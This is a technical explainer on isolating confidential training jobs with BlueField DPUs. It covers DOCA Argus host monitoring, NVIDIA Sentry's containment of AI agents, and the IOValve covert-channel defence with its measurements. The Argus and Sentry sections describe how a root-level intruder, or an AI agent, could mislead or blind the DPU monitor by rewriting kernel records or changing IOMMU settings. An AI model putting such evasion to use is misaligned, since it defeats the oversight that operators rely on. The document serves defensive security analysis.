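| **Host may administer the DPU** | The host can use the network and replace the DPU's software | The host has no network card at first, but can take over the DPU and restore it |
| **Host may not administer the DPU** | The host controls its own queues, within rules that the DPU sets | The host must hand its data to software on the DPU |

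A mediated design such as IOValve needs the bottom-right combination. BlueField provides the settings for it but no ready-made way for a training job to hand over its data at full speed.

### DOCA Argus: the DPU reads the host's memory

Zero-trust mode prevents the host from looking into the DPU, but the DPU, as a PCIe device, can still read the host's memory by DMA. NVIDIA's DOCA Argus, a monitoring program that runs on the DPU, uses this access to look for intruders on the host.

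NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes how Argus monitors the host. Argus first identifies the host's Linux kernel version and loads a matching map of where that kernel keeps its records of running programs, open files and connections. It then copies selected parts of these records by DMA, decodes them, compares the results with a set of rules, and reports events and alerts. The host doesn't need to run monitoring software, which an intruder could switch off.

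Argus's reports include every new process with its full command line, commands typed into Bash, the files each process opens, and the remote address of each TCP connection. By default, it also reports GPU operating data every second. It raises alerts when someone clears the shell history, a process hides itself, or a program runs that was not in the original container image (a packaged copy of an application and everything it needs).

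Argus would probably have detected the PyTorch Lightning attack, because the attack relied on a JavaScript runtime that would not have been in the bank's image. But it could miss stealthier code. The integrity checks that the guide describes apply to compiled programs and libraries, so malicious Python code running inside the normal Python interpreter would pass them, as would malicious code that the bank had built into the approved image. The network events cover TCP connections, so they would not show a library leaking records over RDMA. Argus could also miss a program that starts and finishes between scans.

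An intruder with root who controls the kernel can also rewrite the records that Argus reads from host memory, which NVIDIA's 2026 post calls "the authoritative source of truth" about a system's activity. Root access could also let the intruder stop Argus from reading that memory. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service*, a bare-metal host must either disable its IOMMU or set it to pass addresses through unchanged. The host applies this setting when it starts, so an intruder could turn on full address translation and reboot. Argus can report that it failed to collect data, which would alert the operator, but it could no longer monitor what the intruder was doing. Argus needs no monitoring software on the host, but it depends on the host's IOMMU setting, even though NVIDIA advertised it at launch in 2025 as needing no "reliance on host-based resources".

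NVIDIA also claims that Argus detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than agentless products that run only in software, but its 2026 post doesn't identify the products or the test.

A related product, DOCA Vault, uses information from Argus to control access to files. The DPU presents network storage to the host as a local drive and checks each attempt to open, read or write a file against rules for the process that made it. This could stop a stray program from reading the bank's records, but it would not stop the malicious library, because the rules have to give the training process access.

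### NVIDIA Sentry

In October 2026 NVIDIA announced Sentry, which combines Argus with control over what an AI agent sends and receives. Sentry is part of the OpenShell reference architecture, which *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026) describes as a combination of processors, DPUs and security software to build, monitor and constrain AI agents.

*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a system in which agents run on the server's processors and a BlueField-4 DPU sits on the server's only path to the AI model they use. DOCA Tower, a program on the DPU, intercepts the agents' traffic, ends each encrypted connection at the DPU, reads the request and checks it against the operator's rules. Argus reads the memory of the agent's runtime environment, so a rule can depend on whether that environment still matches an approved version. Specialized AI models look for changes in the agent's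 behaviour. NVIDIA says that Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds, that the agent cannot reach Sentry or know about it, and that Sentry remains trustworthy even if the host is not.

These are a vendor's claims about a product only weeks old. The basic argument is sound, since an agent that takes over its server still has to get past the DPU to reach the model. The claim about memory inspection is weaker, because an agent with root could mislead Argus in the same ways as any other intruder.

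Sentry would do little for the bank's training job. DOCA Tower handles requests to models and tools, but the training servers exchange gradients by RDMA, which does not consist of requests that a proxy could inspect. Sending that traffic through a proxy on the Arm cores would also return it to the slow path.

### When the tenant distrusts the operator

Argus helps the bank watch its own servers if the bank owns the DPU, but a cloud operator that owns the DPU can use Argus to watch the bank. NVIDIA's deployment guide says that Argus works "without any active part from the user or the host", so a tenant might not know that it is running.

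NVIDIA says that Argus protects privacy by extracting only operational and security information, without exposing personally identifiable information. But Argus reports command lines, which sometimes contain passwords, and file names, which can contain customers' names. NVIDIA's assurance also applies only to what Argus reports. Argus's privileges let it read all of the host's memory, and a dishonest operator could run a different program with the same privileges and copy the bank's records. Similarly, whoever runs Sentry's proxy can read agents' requests in plaintext.

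On a bare-metal server, the bank could defend itself by turning on full address translation in the IOMMU, which would limit the DPU to the memory pages its driver needs. But GPUDirect RDMA, like Argus, does not work with full address translation. If a server follows NVIDIA's instructions for fast training, its DPU can therefore also inspect its memory, and the bank would have to give up direct transfers to GPU memory to prevent this.

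The other defence is a confidential virtual machine. In AMD's version, the hypervisor never holds the encryption keys (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). *Extracting Secrets from Encrypted Virtual Machines* (Morbitzer, 2019) notes that the original version of this technology was also meant to protect against DMA attacks, and that encryption hinders the usual methods of inspecting a virtual machine from outside.

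Argus should therefore fail inside a confidential virtual machine, because the kernel records it needs would be in encrypted memory, where the DPU could read at best ciphertext. NVIDIA's guide does not mention confidential virtual machines among the limitations of Argus. *VIA* (2021) explains that such a machine marks some pages as shared and leaves them unencrypted so that it can exchange data with the hypervisor. The DPU could still read those pages, including any data the bank puts there on its way to the network, unless the bank encrypts it first.

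*RealmEye* (2026) presents a method for inspecting confidential virtual machines on Arm processors. It cites an earlier system, 00SEVen, which places a privileged monitoring program inside the virtual machine. This lets the tenant allow inspection, but the monitor then runs on the machine it monitors, an arrangement that Argus was designed to avoid.

*Zero trust ingredients for a modern data center* (Newburn, 2023), a presentation by an NVIDIA engineer, outlines a different arrangement as a "possible future". The protected environment would cover the processor, the GPU and the DPU together, putting the DPU on the tenant's side of the boundary.

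## IOValve: moving the network stack and its buffers onto the DPU

IOValve, a prototype that Lee and colleagues presented at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in October 2025, lets a training job exchange gradients after an administrator hides the network card from the host. The job leaves its data in the host's memory. The DPU fetches the data, encrypts it and sends it to the other servers in fixed-size messages at fixed intervals. When the job has nothing to send, the DPU sends dummy data, so someone watching the cable always sees the same traffic pattern.

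### What the bank has to trust

Lee and colleagues' single goal is to stop untrusted software that processes confidential data in a public cloud from passing that data to anyone the owner has not approved. In the bank's case, the unapproved recipients include a rogue cloud employee who has installed monitoring software on a network switch.

The bank distrusts all the software on the server, including PyTorch, its libraries, the drivers and the operating system. It also distrusts the cloud provider's software and the routers, load balancers and switches that this software controls. The threat model covers every side channel that an attacker can exploit through software alone, including most leaks through shared processor parts such as caches.

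The bank trusts the server's hardware, the building's physical security, and the DPU, including its firmware and the IOValve code. IOValve aims to protect only confidentiality, so it would not prevent the malicious library from crashing the job or secretly corrupting the model.

### Leaving out physical attacks

Lee and colleagues exclude a second network card and other physical attacks from their threat model. To justify this, they divide "the cloud provider" into the company, its employees and outside hackers who have broken in.

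As deterrents for the company, they cite damage to its reputation and legal penalties. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, similarly says that one whistleblower could destroy a multibillion-dollar business. But the same post, by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, argues that neither deterrent applies to national security letters, which are US government demands for records that forbid the company to tell its customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. A company that obeys one breaks no law, and its customers never find out.

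IOValve would still make such an order harder to carry out. The company's administrators could not get the bank's records through their own software, so someone would have to go to the server with equipment. The post calls this kind of attack "loud" because it takes a chain of people who know what is happening.

Lee and colleagues point out that cloud companies have thousands of developers and administrators but few on-site staff, who are watched by guards and cameras. A technician can also reach only one building, while an administrator may be able to reach the whole cloud. The argument about reach is strong, but a physical attack needs little money or time. KU Leuven researchers extracted data from protected cloud servers with a module that cost less than 50 euros. TEE.fail, an attack disclosed two weeks after the IOValve talk, takes about $1,000 of equipment and 15 minutes, according to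 the Ritual employee's post. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that puts the time at three minutes and adds that the attacker must also have compromised the operating system's kernel. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists processors up to the Xeon 6 among those the researchers attacked.

These attacks target the encrypted memory of confidential computing. An IOValve host does not encrypt its memory, so a technician who could read the memory chips would get the bank's records in plaintext. IOValve therefore depends more on locks and guards than a confidential virtual machine does.

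The threat model fits outside hackers best, because someone who breaks into the cloud over the internet can run only software attacks unless they recruit a technician. The bank no longer has to trust thousands of administrators, but it still has to trust the people who have physical access to its servers. This is a clear improvement for a bank renting from a large cloud company, but less of one for a customer that fears the company's government.

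### Four requirements for the server

IOValve works only if the server meets four requirements:

| Requirement | What could go wrong without it | How the prototype meets it |
|---|---|---|
| The DPU is the server's only network device | The library could send data through another card | No other card, and no cables in the motherboard's own network ports |
| The DPU ignores administration commands from the host | The library could replace the DPU's firmware or expose its RNIC | Zero-trust mode, with the RNIC hidden from the host |
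| The DPU can reset the host and reinstall its software | The bank could not set up the host without the cloud's software | A cable from the DPU's management port to the server's BMC |
| One tenant controls the DPU | Another tenant on the DPU could spy through shared hardware | The experimenters had the DPUs to themselves |

The prototype's DPU also plugs directly into the motherboard, without another PCIe switch in between. With these settings, the host sees only the DPU's DMA device, which the host needs to make its buffers available to the DPU.

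The bank cannot check the first requirement remotely, because a DPU's attestation report describes only the DPU and does not show whether someone has added a second network card to the server. The bank has to rely on the cloud company's physical security for this.

### Starting the DPU, then the host

The bank starts with a DPU that contains none of its software. Lee and colleagues describe the setup as follows:

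1. When the DPU powers on, it starts a small Linux system with a web server that waits for a request from the bank.
2. The DPU downloads the image that the bank has chosen, stores it on a separate partition and restarts from it. This image contains IOValve's DPU software.
3. The bank sends the DPU a second image, this one for the host. It contains Linux, the GPU drivers, PyTorch and a small IOValve library.
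4. The DPU resets the host through the BMC and makes it start from the second image, either over the network or from a drive that the DPU emulates.
5. If the DPU's attestation report shows the approved software, the bank sends the DPU its secret keys.

BlueField can produce such reports through SPDM, a standard protocol with which a device proves its identity and which firmware it is running. Each DPU gets its own keys, which never reach the host, and uses them to set up encrypted connections to the other DPUs and to the bank's own machines. The bank doesn't need an attestation report from the host, because the design already assumes that the host's software is hostile.

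Lee and colleagues leave these steps to existing tools and don't test them. The bank would need to test them before relying on IOValve, because a DPU that received the keys while running the wrong software could leak everything.

After this setup, the DPU accepts no new code or rules until its next reset. It exchanges data only with the bank's own machines and the partner servers whose keys the bank specified, and it blocks any traffic that isn't authenticated and encrypted with those keys. An IOValve server has no connection for downloading packages, which the library could use on a Nitro server if the bank had opened one.

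The bank also has to load its records and collect the finished model. If the bank's machine cannot send and receive a regular stream as a DPU does, the DPU stores the complete input on its own drive before passing it to the host. It stores the results in the same way before delivering them. Otherwise, the library could vary how fast it read its input, and an observer could see the variation on the connection to the bank. The prototype's DPU has a 128-gigabyte drive, but a 70-billion-parameter model with two-byte weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so the DPU would have to deliver such a model in parts.

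### One message from server A to server B

IOValve's buffers are rings like those of an ordinary network card, but every slot has the same size, 256 kibibytes by default in the application tests. The sender (the producer) writes each item at the head of the ring, and the receiver (the consumer) removes it at the tail. Each pair of servers has one set of rings for each direction.

Suppose that a GPU on server A has computed some gradients and that server B needs them:

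1. PyTorch calls NCCL, which passes the message to an IOValve plugin. The prototype has no direct link between the GPU and the DPU, so the data first moves from the GPU into A's host memory.
2. The *adapter*, IOValve's library on the host, writes the data into the next free slot of the host's send ring and moves the head forward.
3. The *puller*, a thread on A's DPU, regularly checks that ring. When it finds a new item and has a free slot of its own, it has the DPU's DMA engine copy the item into the DPU's send buffer.
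4. The *regularizer*, another program on A's DPU, waits for the next scheduled sending time. It checks whether B's DPU has space and, if so, starts an RDMA write.
5. A's network hardware encrypts the packets and sends them. B's network hardware decrypts them and writes the data into the receive buffer on B's DPU, without involving B's Arm cores.
6. The *pusher*, a thread on B's DPU, regularly checks the receive ring in B's host memory. When it finds a free slot, it has the DMA engine copy the item there.
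7. The adapter on B takes the item out of the ring, and NCCL delivers it to the GPU.

In IOValve, a message crosses the PCIe bus by DMA twice and the network by RDMA once. With ordinary host RDMA, NCCL uses only the RDMA transfer between the hosts. IOValve adds the two DMA copies because each separates the untrusted host from the network.

The Arm cores calculate where each item is and where it should go, then give the two addresses to the DMA or RDMA hardware, which copies the data. At 256 KiB per message, a 100 Gb/s link can carry about 48,000 messages, or 12.5 GB, per second. Because the cores manage these messages without moving the data, a mediated design can serve a fast link with modest cores.

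### Three rules for memory

Blocking and encrypting traffic does not require separate memory. The separation is there to stop the library from signalling through delays by flooding the host's memory. It rests on three rules:

- The host cannot access the DPU's memory, so it cannot read, change or slow down the buffers that hold outgoing messages.
- The NIC cannot access the host's memory, so a flood of requests there cannot delay a packet that the NIC is sending.
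- The host cannot access or congest the link between the NIC and the DPU's memory. On BlueField-3 the NIC and the Arm cores are connected by an internal network of their own, so their traffic doesn't have to pass through the PCIe switch that the host uses.

The second rule also excludes GPUDirect RDMA in its usual form, because the NIC may read only from the DPU's memory.

Lee and colleagues write that the first rule needed no special setting because BlueField denies the host access to the DPU's memory by default. They cite a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How to deal with dma on the host to access DPU's memory*, which is weak evidence. In it, the user hlnan21 reports getting a "not supported" error when trying to reach the memory of an older BlueField-2 from the host, and concludes that the DPU apparently has to run the copy. Nobody from NVIDIA confirms this. NVIDIA's *DMA Programming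 Guide* for version 2.0.2 of DOCA, its software kit for BlueField, is better evidence. According to the guide, only programs running on the DPU could copy to or from the other side's memory. The prototype used the slightly newer version 2.2.

NVIDIA's software has since become more flexible. NVIDIA's *DOCA Core* explains how a program on the DPU can share some of the DPU's memory with the host, and *DOCA DMA* lists copying between host and DPU memory under the host's control as a supported use. The DPU's software still has to offer the memory first, and IOValve's software doesn't, so the rule should still hold. But anyone who builds IOValve with the current kit should test the rule and make sure that no other program on the DPU shares memory with the host.

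### The DPU pulls and the host never pushes

In IOValve, the host places each outgoing item in its own memory, and the DPU polls for it on its own schedule. The host does not notify the DPU, whereas an ordinary driver notifies the card when it has something to send.

Before the DPU can copy data itself, the host must describe its buffers to the DPU. In NVIDIA's example DMA copy application, the host creates a descriptor of a memory region and sends it to the DPU with the buffer's address and length, which is all the information the DPU needs. IOValve's adapter registers its buffers in advance, and the puller and pusher use them for as long as the job runs.

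To push data, the host would need write access to the DPU's memory, which the first rule forbids. The host would also control the timing, so the library could alternate bursts of data with pauses. Each burst would compete with the NIC for the DPU's memory and might slow down the packets on the wire. When the DPU pulls the data instead, it limits how much arrives and when.

The library can still slow the puller by flooding the host's memory, which the puller has to read. Fewer real items then reach the DPU's send buffer, but the regularizer fills the empty places with dummy messages and keeps to its schedule, so the delay never appears on the network. Likewise, if the library on server B stops emptying its receive ring, the buffer on B's DPU fills up, and A's DPU sends dummies until there is space again.

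The host can't interfere with receiving either, because the pusher writes to the host's memory and the host never reads from the DPU. IOValve keeps the send and receive rings separate and gives each its own queue of DMA commands, so the puller and pusher can run without waiting for each other.

### Two counters to catch a half-finished update

The host and the DPU share the rings in the host's memory, but their different processors may make memory changes visible in a different order. The DPU could get an inconsistent result if it reads the head position while the adapter is changing it. Programs on the same processor solve this with locks or special instructions, but these don't work across PCIe in this arrangement. NVIDIA offers a synchronization tool for BlueField, but Lee and colleagues found it slow and wanted a method that would also work on other DPUs.

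The solution is to place one counter before the ring's position data and another after it. The writer raises the first counter, changes the position, and then sets the second counter equal to the first. The reader copies the whole record from beginning to end and discards the copy if the counters differ.

Suppose that both counters of the host's send ring stand at 20 and that the head is at slot 3. The adapter writes a new item into slot 3, raises the first counter to 21, moves the head to slot 4 and sets the second counter to 21. The DPU might copy the record at any point during this update:

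| When the DPU makes its copy | First counter | Head | Second counter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20 | 3 | 20 | Accepts the copy and finds nothing new |
| After the adapter has raised only the first counter | 21 | 3 | 20 | Discards the copy |
| During the update, starting before it and finishing after it | 20 | 4 | 21 | Discards the copy |
| After the update | 21 | 4 | 21 | Accepts the copy and fetches the item in slot 3 |

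A discarded copy costs little, because the DPU will check again shortly.

The counters don't catch every race. The DPU could read the first counter just before the adapter raises it, then the new head, then the second counter just before the adapter changes that. It would get 20, 4 and 20 and accept a copy made in the middle of an update. This is harmless here because the adapter writes the item into its slot before it changes the counters or the head, so the DPU would fetch a complete item slightly early.

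The usual alternative is a single counter that is odd during an update and even otherwise. A reader must check it before and after reading the data, which would take additional DMA commands. With a counter at each end, one copy contains the data and both counters.

The adapter must also determine which slots the DPU has emptied. It cannot read the DPU's memory, so the DPU writes a copy of its record into a separate buffer on the host, and the adapter checks the counters there in the same way.

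A malicious library could ignore this procedure and write any number into the record as the host's head position. The DPU uses that position only to decide whether there is something to fetch. It calculates the slot's address from its own tail position, which the host cannot change. A false head position can make the DPU fetch an old or incomplete item or miss a real one, which may damage the training job, but it does not let the library choose which memory the DPU reads.

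### A constant stream between the DPUs

The connection between the DPUs is the only part of the route that an outside observer can see. For each partner server in turn, the regularizer uses a small RDMA read to check the state of the partner's receive buffer, then sends a large RDMA write. The write contains real data if the regularizer has an item to send and the partner has space for it. Otherwise it contains dummy data, which goes to a part of the partner's memory that no program reads. If a real item is too short, the regularizer pads it to the full length.

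The reads are all one size and the writes are all another. Encryption makes real and dummy data look alike, so the observer sees random-looking packets at regular intervals.

Suppose the library tries to signal with gaps of one and two milliseconds, as in the earlier example. If the DPU sends one 256-kibibyte message about every 21 microseconds, it fills the shorter gap with about 48 dummy messages and the longer gap with about 95, so the stream on the cable doesn't change. The library also can't signal with message lengths, because they are all equal, or hide data in unused packet header fields, because the DPU writes the headers.

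A program could also leak information through the number of connections it opens, for example by using two to signal one thing and three to signal another. IOValve therefore sets up the connections between each pair of DPUs when the system starts and keeps them until it shuts down, however many connections the training software opens. The adapter combines the software's connections on the host before the data reaches the DPU, which also keeps the DPU's code simpler.

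Sending at a constant rate is an old defence against traffic analysis, but it wastes capacity when a program has little to send. Newer methods waste less by adjusting the rate to the traffic while limiting how much an observer can learn statistically. Lee and colleagues reject these methods because their designers generally assumed an honest program that wanted to hide its traffic. Each visible adjustment leaks a little about what the program is doing. An honest program may leak almost nothing useful this way, but a malicious one can trigger adjustments deliberately and combine many small leaks into a message. A constant rate also suits collective communication, since training jobs tend to send messages of similar size in a regular pattern.

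Because the host is untrusted, the DPU has to encrypt the traffic, and at these speeds it needs hardware to do so. InfiniBand had no widely available encryption that the DPU could use. IOValve therefore uses RoCEv2, the version of RDMA over Ethernet that carries RDMA messages inside UDP, an ordinary internet packet format. BlueField's hardware can encrypt UDP packets with IPsec, a standard method for protecting internet traffic. As a result, the prototype requires Ethernet.

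### The NCCL plugin and the amount of code

Training programs need no changes to run on IOValve. NCCL can support unusual networks through plugins that provide a few basic functions, such as listening for a connection, starting a send or receive, and testing whether a transfer has finished. The IOValve plugin turns NCCL's requests into entries in the host's rings. If a ring is full, the plugin tries again the next time NCCL tests the transfer.

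| Component | Where it runs | Must the bank trust it? | Lines of C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCCL plugin | Host | No | 350 |
| Adapter | Host | No | 258 |
| Ring buffer code | Host and DPU | Yes, on the DPU | 255 |
| Puller and pusher | DPU | Yes | 805 |
| Regularizer | DPU | Yes | 893 |

The bank has to trust fewer than 2,000 lines of IOValve's own code, which one person could review carefully. It also has to trust everything beneath that code, which on the prototype's DPU includes Ubuntu Linux, NVIDIA's DOCA libraries, the RDMA libraries and NVIDIA's firmware. Lee and colleagues don't include these in their counts, but a flaw in any of them could breach the boundary even if IOValve's code were perfect. The trusted computing base is therefore much larger than the count in the table, although it still excludes the whole training stack, which changes more often.

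IOValve's simple interface reduces the risk further. It has no message types or variable lengths for the DPU to interpret, and mistakes in handling those often lead to memory errors that attackers can exploit. The DPU copies blocks of one size between fixed addresses and sends them to a fixed list of partners. AWS's Nitro cards must handle a much wider range of requests from a bare-metal tenant. This advantage applies only to IOValve's software, because the host can still send PCIe requests to the BlueField hardware and firmware.

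### Why not a separate box or a proxy?

A guard could also be a *middlebox* instead of running on a DPU. A middlebox is a separate machine, typically a programmable switch or an ordinary computer, on the network cable between the server and the rest of the data centre. Lee and colleagues reject this option mainly because the cloud provider usually operates the middlebox and uses it for many servers, such as all those in a rack. The bank would need to control a separate middlebox for each server, which is less practical than using a DPU that the cloud provider has already installed.

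IOValve also argues that the host could overload a middlebox with arbitrary packets and create a covert channel through the congestion. This argument is weaker, because a middlebox could also send at a constant rate and fill gaps with dummy packets. The host's packets would then matter only if they slowed the middlebox's own sending. A DPU does have the advantage of controlling how much data it takes from the host, whereas a middlebox has to handle whatever packets arrive.

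A *sidecar* is a proxy program that runs next to an application and filters or encrypts its traffic. It needs no new hardware, but it fails against this threat because it depends on the operating system or hypervisor to send all traffic through it, and the bank trusts neither. It also shares the server's processors and memory with the malicious library, which can slow the sidecar down and use the delays to send signals.

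Another approach enforces isolation on the server itself, in firmware below the operating system. *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents MICA, which extends the firmware for confidential virtual machines on Arm processors. Like IOValve, MICA lets data owners use code they don't trust. Each component runs in its own confidential virtual machine, and the owner writes a policy that states which machines may share memory and which may communicate with the host. The firmware enforces the policy and includes it in the attestation report.

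In one example from Al Sadi and colleagues, an AI agent can communicate only with a small gateway machine that checks every destination before contacting it, so any code the agent generates and runs has no direct access to the outside world. They report that MICA adds 7% to the firmware's trusted code and 2–4% to virtual machine startup time. Because the virtual machines exchange data through protected memory, messages between them arrive 2.5 to 14.5 times faster than encrypted messages through ordinary shared memory.

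MICA would suit a customer who rents part of a server, whereas IOValve needs a whole machine. It would do less for the bank's training job, because it controls communication among virtual machines on one server and the job spans six GPU servers. Its speed tests also used machines with 512 megabytes of memory. MICA does not address timing channels. The library could delay the messages it passes to the gateway or compete with it for the server's memory, and an observer on the network might be able to read the resulting gaps between messages. IOValve closes that channel by giving the guard its own processor and memory, but this requires copying every message through the DPU.

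## IOValve: what was measured, what it costs and how it would scale

Lee and colleagues tested whether a hostile host can still influence the timing of network traffic, and measured how much time a job loses because every message passes through the DPU.

### Two servers and one cable

The test bed consisted of two servers connected directly by a single Ethernet cable. Each server had 24 processor cores, 256 GiB of memory, a BlueField-3 DPU with 16 GiB of its own memory, and one NVIDIA Tesla P40 GPU. The DPU's ports support 200 gigabits per second, but hardware constraints limited the link to 100.

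NVIDIA released the P40 in 2016, and the bank's H100s are tens of times faster at training. The P40s also could not exchange data directly with the DPUs, so everything went through host memory, as it did in the baseline, which used ordinary NCCL with RDMA between the hosts. The setup is adequate for testing whether the host can disturb the network, but it is weaker evidence of IOValve's overhead on a current cluster.

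### Can a busy host slow the network?

The only option left to the library is to try to slow the NIC by overloading a resource that the host and the DPU share. Lee and colleagues identified two such resources, the host's memory and the DPU's PCIe switch, and wrote or borrowed a program to overload each.

Lee and colleagues used qperf, a network testing tool, to measure how load on a server affects network latency. One machine wrote 64 bytes into the server's memory by RDMA and timed how long the acknowledgment took. The server's NIC answers without involving the server's processor, so any delay comes from the hardware on the way. Meanwhile, all the server's cores either flooded its memory with requests or repeatedly read the DPU's PCIe configuration. They took 1,000 measurements in each condition, first with the network buffers in host memory and then with them in DPU memory, as in IOValve.

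They compared the results using the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) statistic. It is the largest difference, at any time limit, between the share of one set of measurements that falls below the limit and the share of the other set that does. Suppose 50% of the undisturbed round trips finish within 7.05 microseconds, but only 43.1% of those during a memory flood do. If the shares differ by no more than this at any other limit, the statistic is 0.069. A value of 0 means the two sets have the same distribution, and 1 means some limit separates them perfectly.

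| Load on the receiving host | Buffers in host memory | K-S statistic | Buffers in DPU memory | K-S statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.06 µs | | 7.04 µs | |
| Memory flood | 8.75 µs (44% longer) | 1 | 7.09 µs (0.7% longer) | 0.069 |
| PCIe flood | 20% longer | 0.997 | 0.85% longer | 0.09 |

With an ordinary network card, an observer could tell from a single measurement whether the host was flooding its memory. Moving the buffers to the DPU removed almost all of this effect but made the undisturbed round trip about one microsecond longer, because the DPU's memory is slower than the host's.

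### The small difference that remains

In their conference slides, Lee and colleagues label the result for DPU memory "Indistinguishable", which is too strong. With 1,000 measurements on each side, the usual 5% threshold for the K-S statistic is 1.36 × √(2/1,000), or about 0.061, and both 0.069 and 0.09 exceed it. If the floods had no effect, chance would produce a value of 0.069 or more about 2% of the time, and 0.09 or more less than 0.1% of the time.

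The floods may not have caused these differences, however. If Lee and colleagues took all the undisturbed measurements first and all the disturbed ones afterwards, a slight change in temperature or clock speed between the runs could shift the results by 0.05 microseconds. They don't report comparing two undisturbed sets with each other or switching the flood on and off in random order, either of which would settle this.

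Even a real difference of this size would make a poor covert channel. An observer who used one measurement to guess whether the host was flooding its memory would be right about 53% of the time. The observer would need to combine about 570 independent measurements to read one bit with 95% accuracy. Arch Linux's manual page for qperf shows tests that run for a set time, so each of the 1,000 measurements is probably an average over many round trips. If each run took two seconds, reading one bit would take 19 minutes and reading a 256-bit key would take more than three days. On an unprotected server, where one measurement per bit is enough, the same method would leak the key in about 8.5 minutes.

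The regularizer, which sends IOValve's messages at fixed times, was also off during these tests. Lee and colleagues turned it off because its own delays would have hidden the effect they were looking for. In normal operation it should absorb a 0.05-microsecond delay in preparing a message, since it sends one only about every 21 microseconds. But it may not hide everything, because the NIC at the other end acknowledges writes and answers reads as soon as it can rather than at fixed times. Someone watching the cable could measure the gap between a request and its answer, and a flood that slowed the answering DPU would lengthen that gap.

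Copying between the host and the DPU was also turned off, which is a more serious omission. When the library sends at full speed, the DMA engine writes up to 12.5 gigabytes per second into the DPU's memory, and the NIC reads outgoing messages from the same memory. Most of this load disappears when the library sends nothing, so the host can influence how busy the DPU's memory is, even though it cannot access that memory. If the load delays the NIC even slightly, the library could signal by alternating between sending and staying idle.

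The bank would need a test of the complete system before trusting it with very valuable data. The test would record packet times on the cable while a hostile program switched at random between sending, staying idle and flooding the host's memory. The published results strongly support the main claim that separate memory closes the large channel an ordinary network card leaves open, but they do not show that the system has no leaks.

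### Latency, throughput and message size

IOValve adds two DMA copies to the single transfer that ordinary RDMA needs. Lee and colleagues measured the resulting delay for messages from 64 bytes to 128 kibibytes and found it between 77.4% and 2.8 times higher than with ordinary NCCL. Switches between the servers would add delay to both systems and so shrink the relative difference.

Throughput was affected less, because the copies and the transfer between the DPUs can run at the same time. The DPU can fetch the next message while one is still on the cable. For transfers of up to one mebibyte, IOValve's throughput was 16.8% to 39.1% lower.

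The penalty for collective communication depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. Lee and colleagues tested AllGather, AllReduce and ReduceScatter:

| Data per operation | Reported reduction in throughput, with 256-kibibyte messages |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 MB | 60.9% to 6.1 times |
| 2 to 30 MB | 34.1% to 90.4% |
| More than 30 MB | 18.7% to 39.1% |

The rows make more sense if the percentages state how much faster ordinary NCCL was than IOValve. If they are literal reductions, a throughput 90.4% lower would be less than a tenth of the original, which is worse than one six times lower. On the largest exchanges, IOValve reached between 72% and 84% of ordinary throughput under the first reading, and between 61% and 81% under the second.

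The penalty is largest for small exchanges because IOValve pads every message to the same length. A 64-byte message becomes 4,096 times larger, at 256 kibibytes. With 64-kibibyte messages, the penalty for exchanges under 2 megabytes fell to between 30% and 3.5 times. Messages of 512 kibibytes or one mebibyte performed worse than 256-kibibyte ones because the extra delay outweighed the small gain in throughput.

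IOValve could reduce the waste by using several message lengths, but the library could then signal through the choice of length. Lee and colleagues leave open how much of this leakage an owner could tolerate. It would be safer for the bank to pick one length that suits its job before the job starts, since the library cannot influence that decision.

### Why the applications slowed down so little

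Lee and colleagues then ran three kinds of real work without modifying the programs:

| Job | Cost of IOValve |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3 with 8 or 70 billion parameters | 2.1% to 4.1% more time |
| Generating text with the 8-billion-parameter model, for 1 to 50 prompts at once | 0.2% to 8.5% lower throughput |
| Training a small model of molecular motion with DeePMD | 3.4% more time |
| Fine-tuning a larger DeePMD model | 5.1% more time |

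These overheads are much smaller than the network penalties because the GPUs spent most of their time computing. Suppose a job spends 90 minutes computing and 10 minutes waiting for the network. If IOValve makes each transfer take 1.4 times as long, the wait grows to 14 minutes and the job takes 104 minutes instead of 100, which is 4% longer. Training software can also overlap transfers with computation, in which case some of the extra delay does not lengthen the job.

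By the same arithmetic, if the GPUs compute ten times as fast and the network stays the same, the job computes for 9 minutes and waits for 10. With IOValve, it takes 23 minutes instead of 19, or 21% longer. Real clusters pair faster GPUs with faster networks, but then IOValve has to keep up with those networks. The 2.1% to 4.1% figure therefore applies to P40s on a 100-gigabit link and probably understates the overhead on current hardware.

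The fine-tuning method also kept network traffic low. Lee and colleagues used QLoRA, which stores the original model at four bits per weight, leaves it unchanged and trains only a small set of additional weights. They combined it with fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores part of the model and collects the rest from the others as needed. For a 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, each GPU must receive the other's half of the weights twice per training step, about 35 gigabytes in total. In full fine-tuning with two-byte weights, each GPU would receive 140 gigabytes of weights and 70 gigabytes of gradients per step, six times as much in total. The bank wants full fine-tuning, so its job would depend more heavily on the network than the one in the test.

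The setup of the text-generation test also favoured IOValve. IOValve was 1.4% slower with 20 prompts at once, where both systems reached their highest throughput. But the test ran without a key-value cache, the standard way to store intermediate results for earlier words so that the model doesn't recalculate them for each new one. Without it, the GPUs do much more computation and exchange results for the whole text at every step.

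With a cache, they would exchange results only for the newest token, a word or part of a word. In Llama 3 8B these results take 8 kibibytes per prompt, so an exchange for 20 prompts takes 160 kibibytes. This is smaller than a single IOValve message and falls in the range where the penalty is highest. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that IOValve suits chatbots poorly, but attribute this to the unpredictable lengths of questions and answers. Large batches of text generation might also slow down more with a cache than their results suggest.

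### Giving up direct transfers from GPU memory

IOValve rules out GPUDirect RDMA, so data from a GPU has to go through the host's memory. *Affordable HPC* (Wu, Wang and Kutscher, 2024) describes this detour as a potential bottleneck when GPUs on different machines exchange data. The P40 tests could not measure the detour's effect on performance because their baseline also sent data through host memory.

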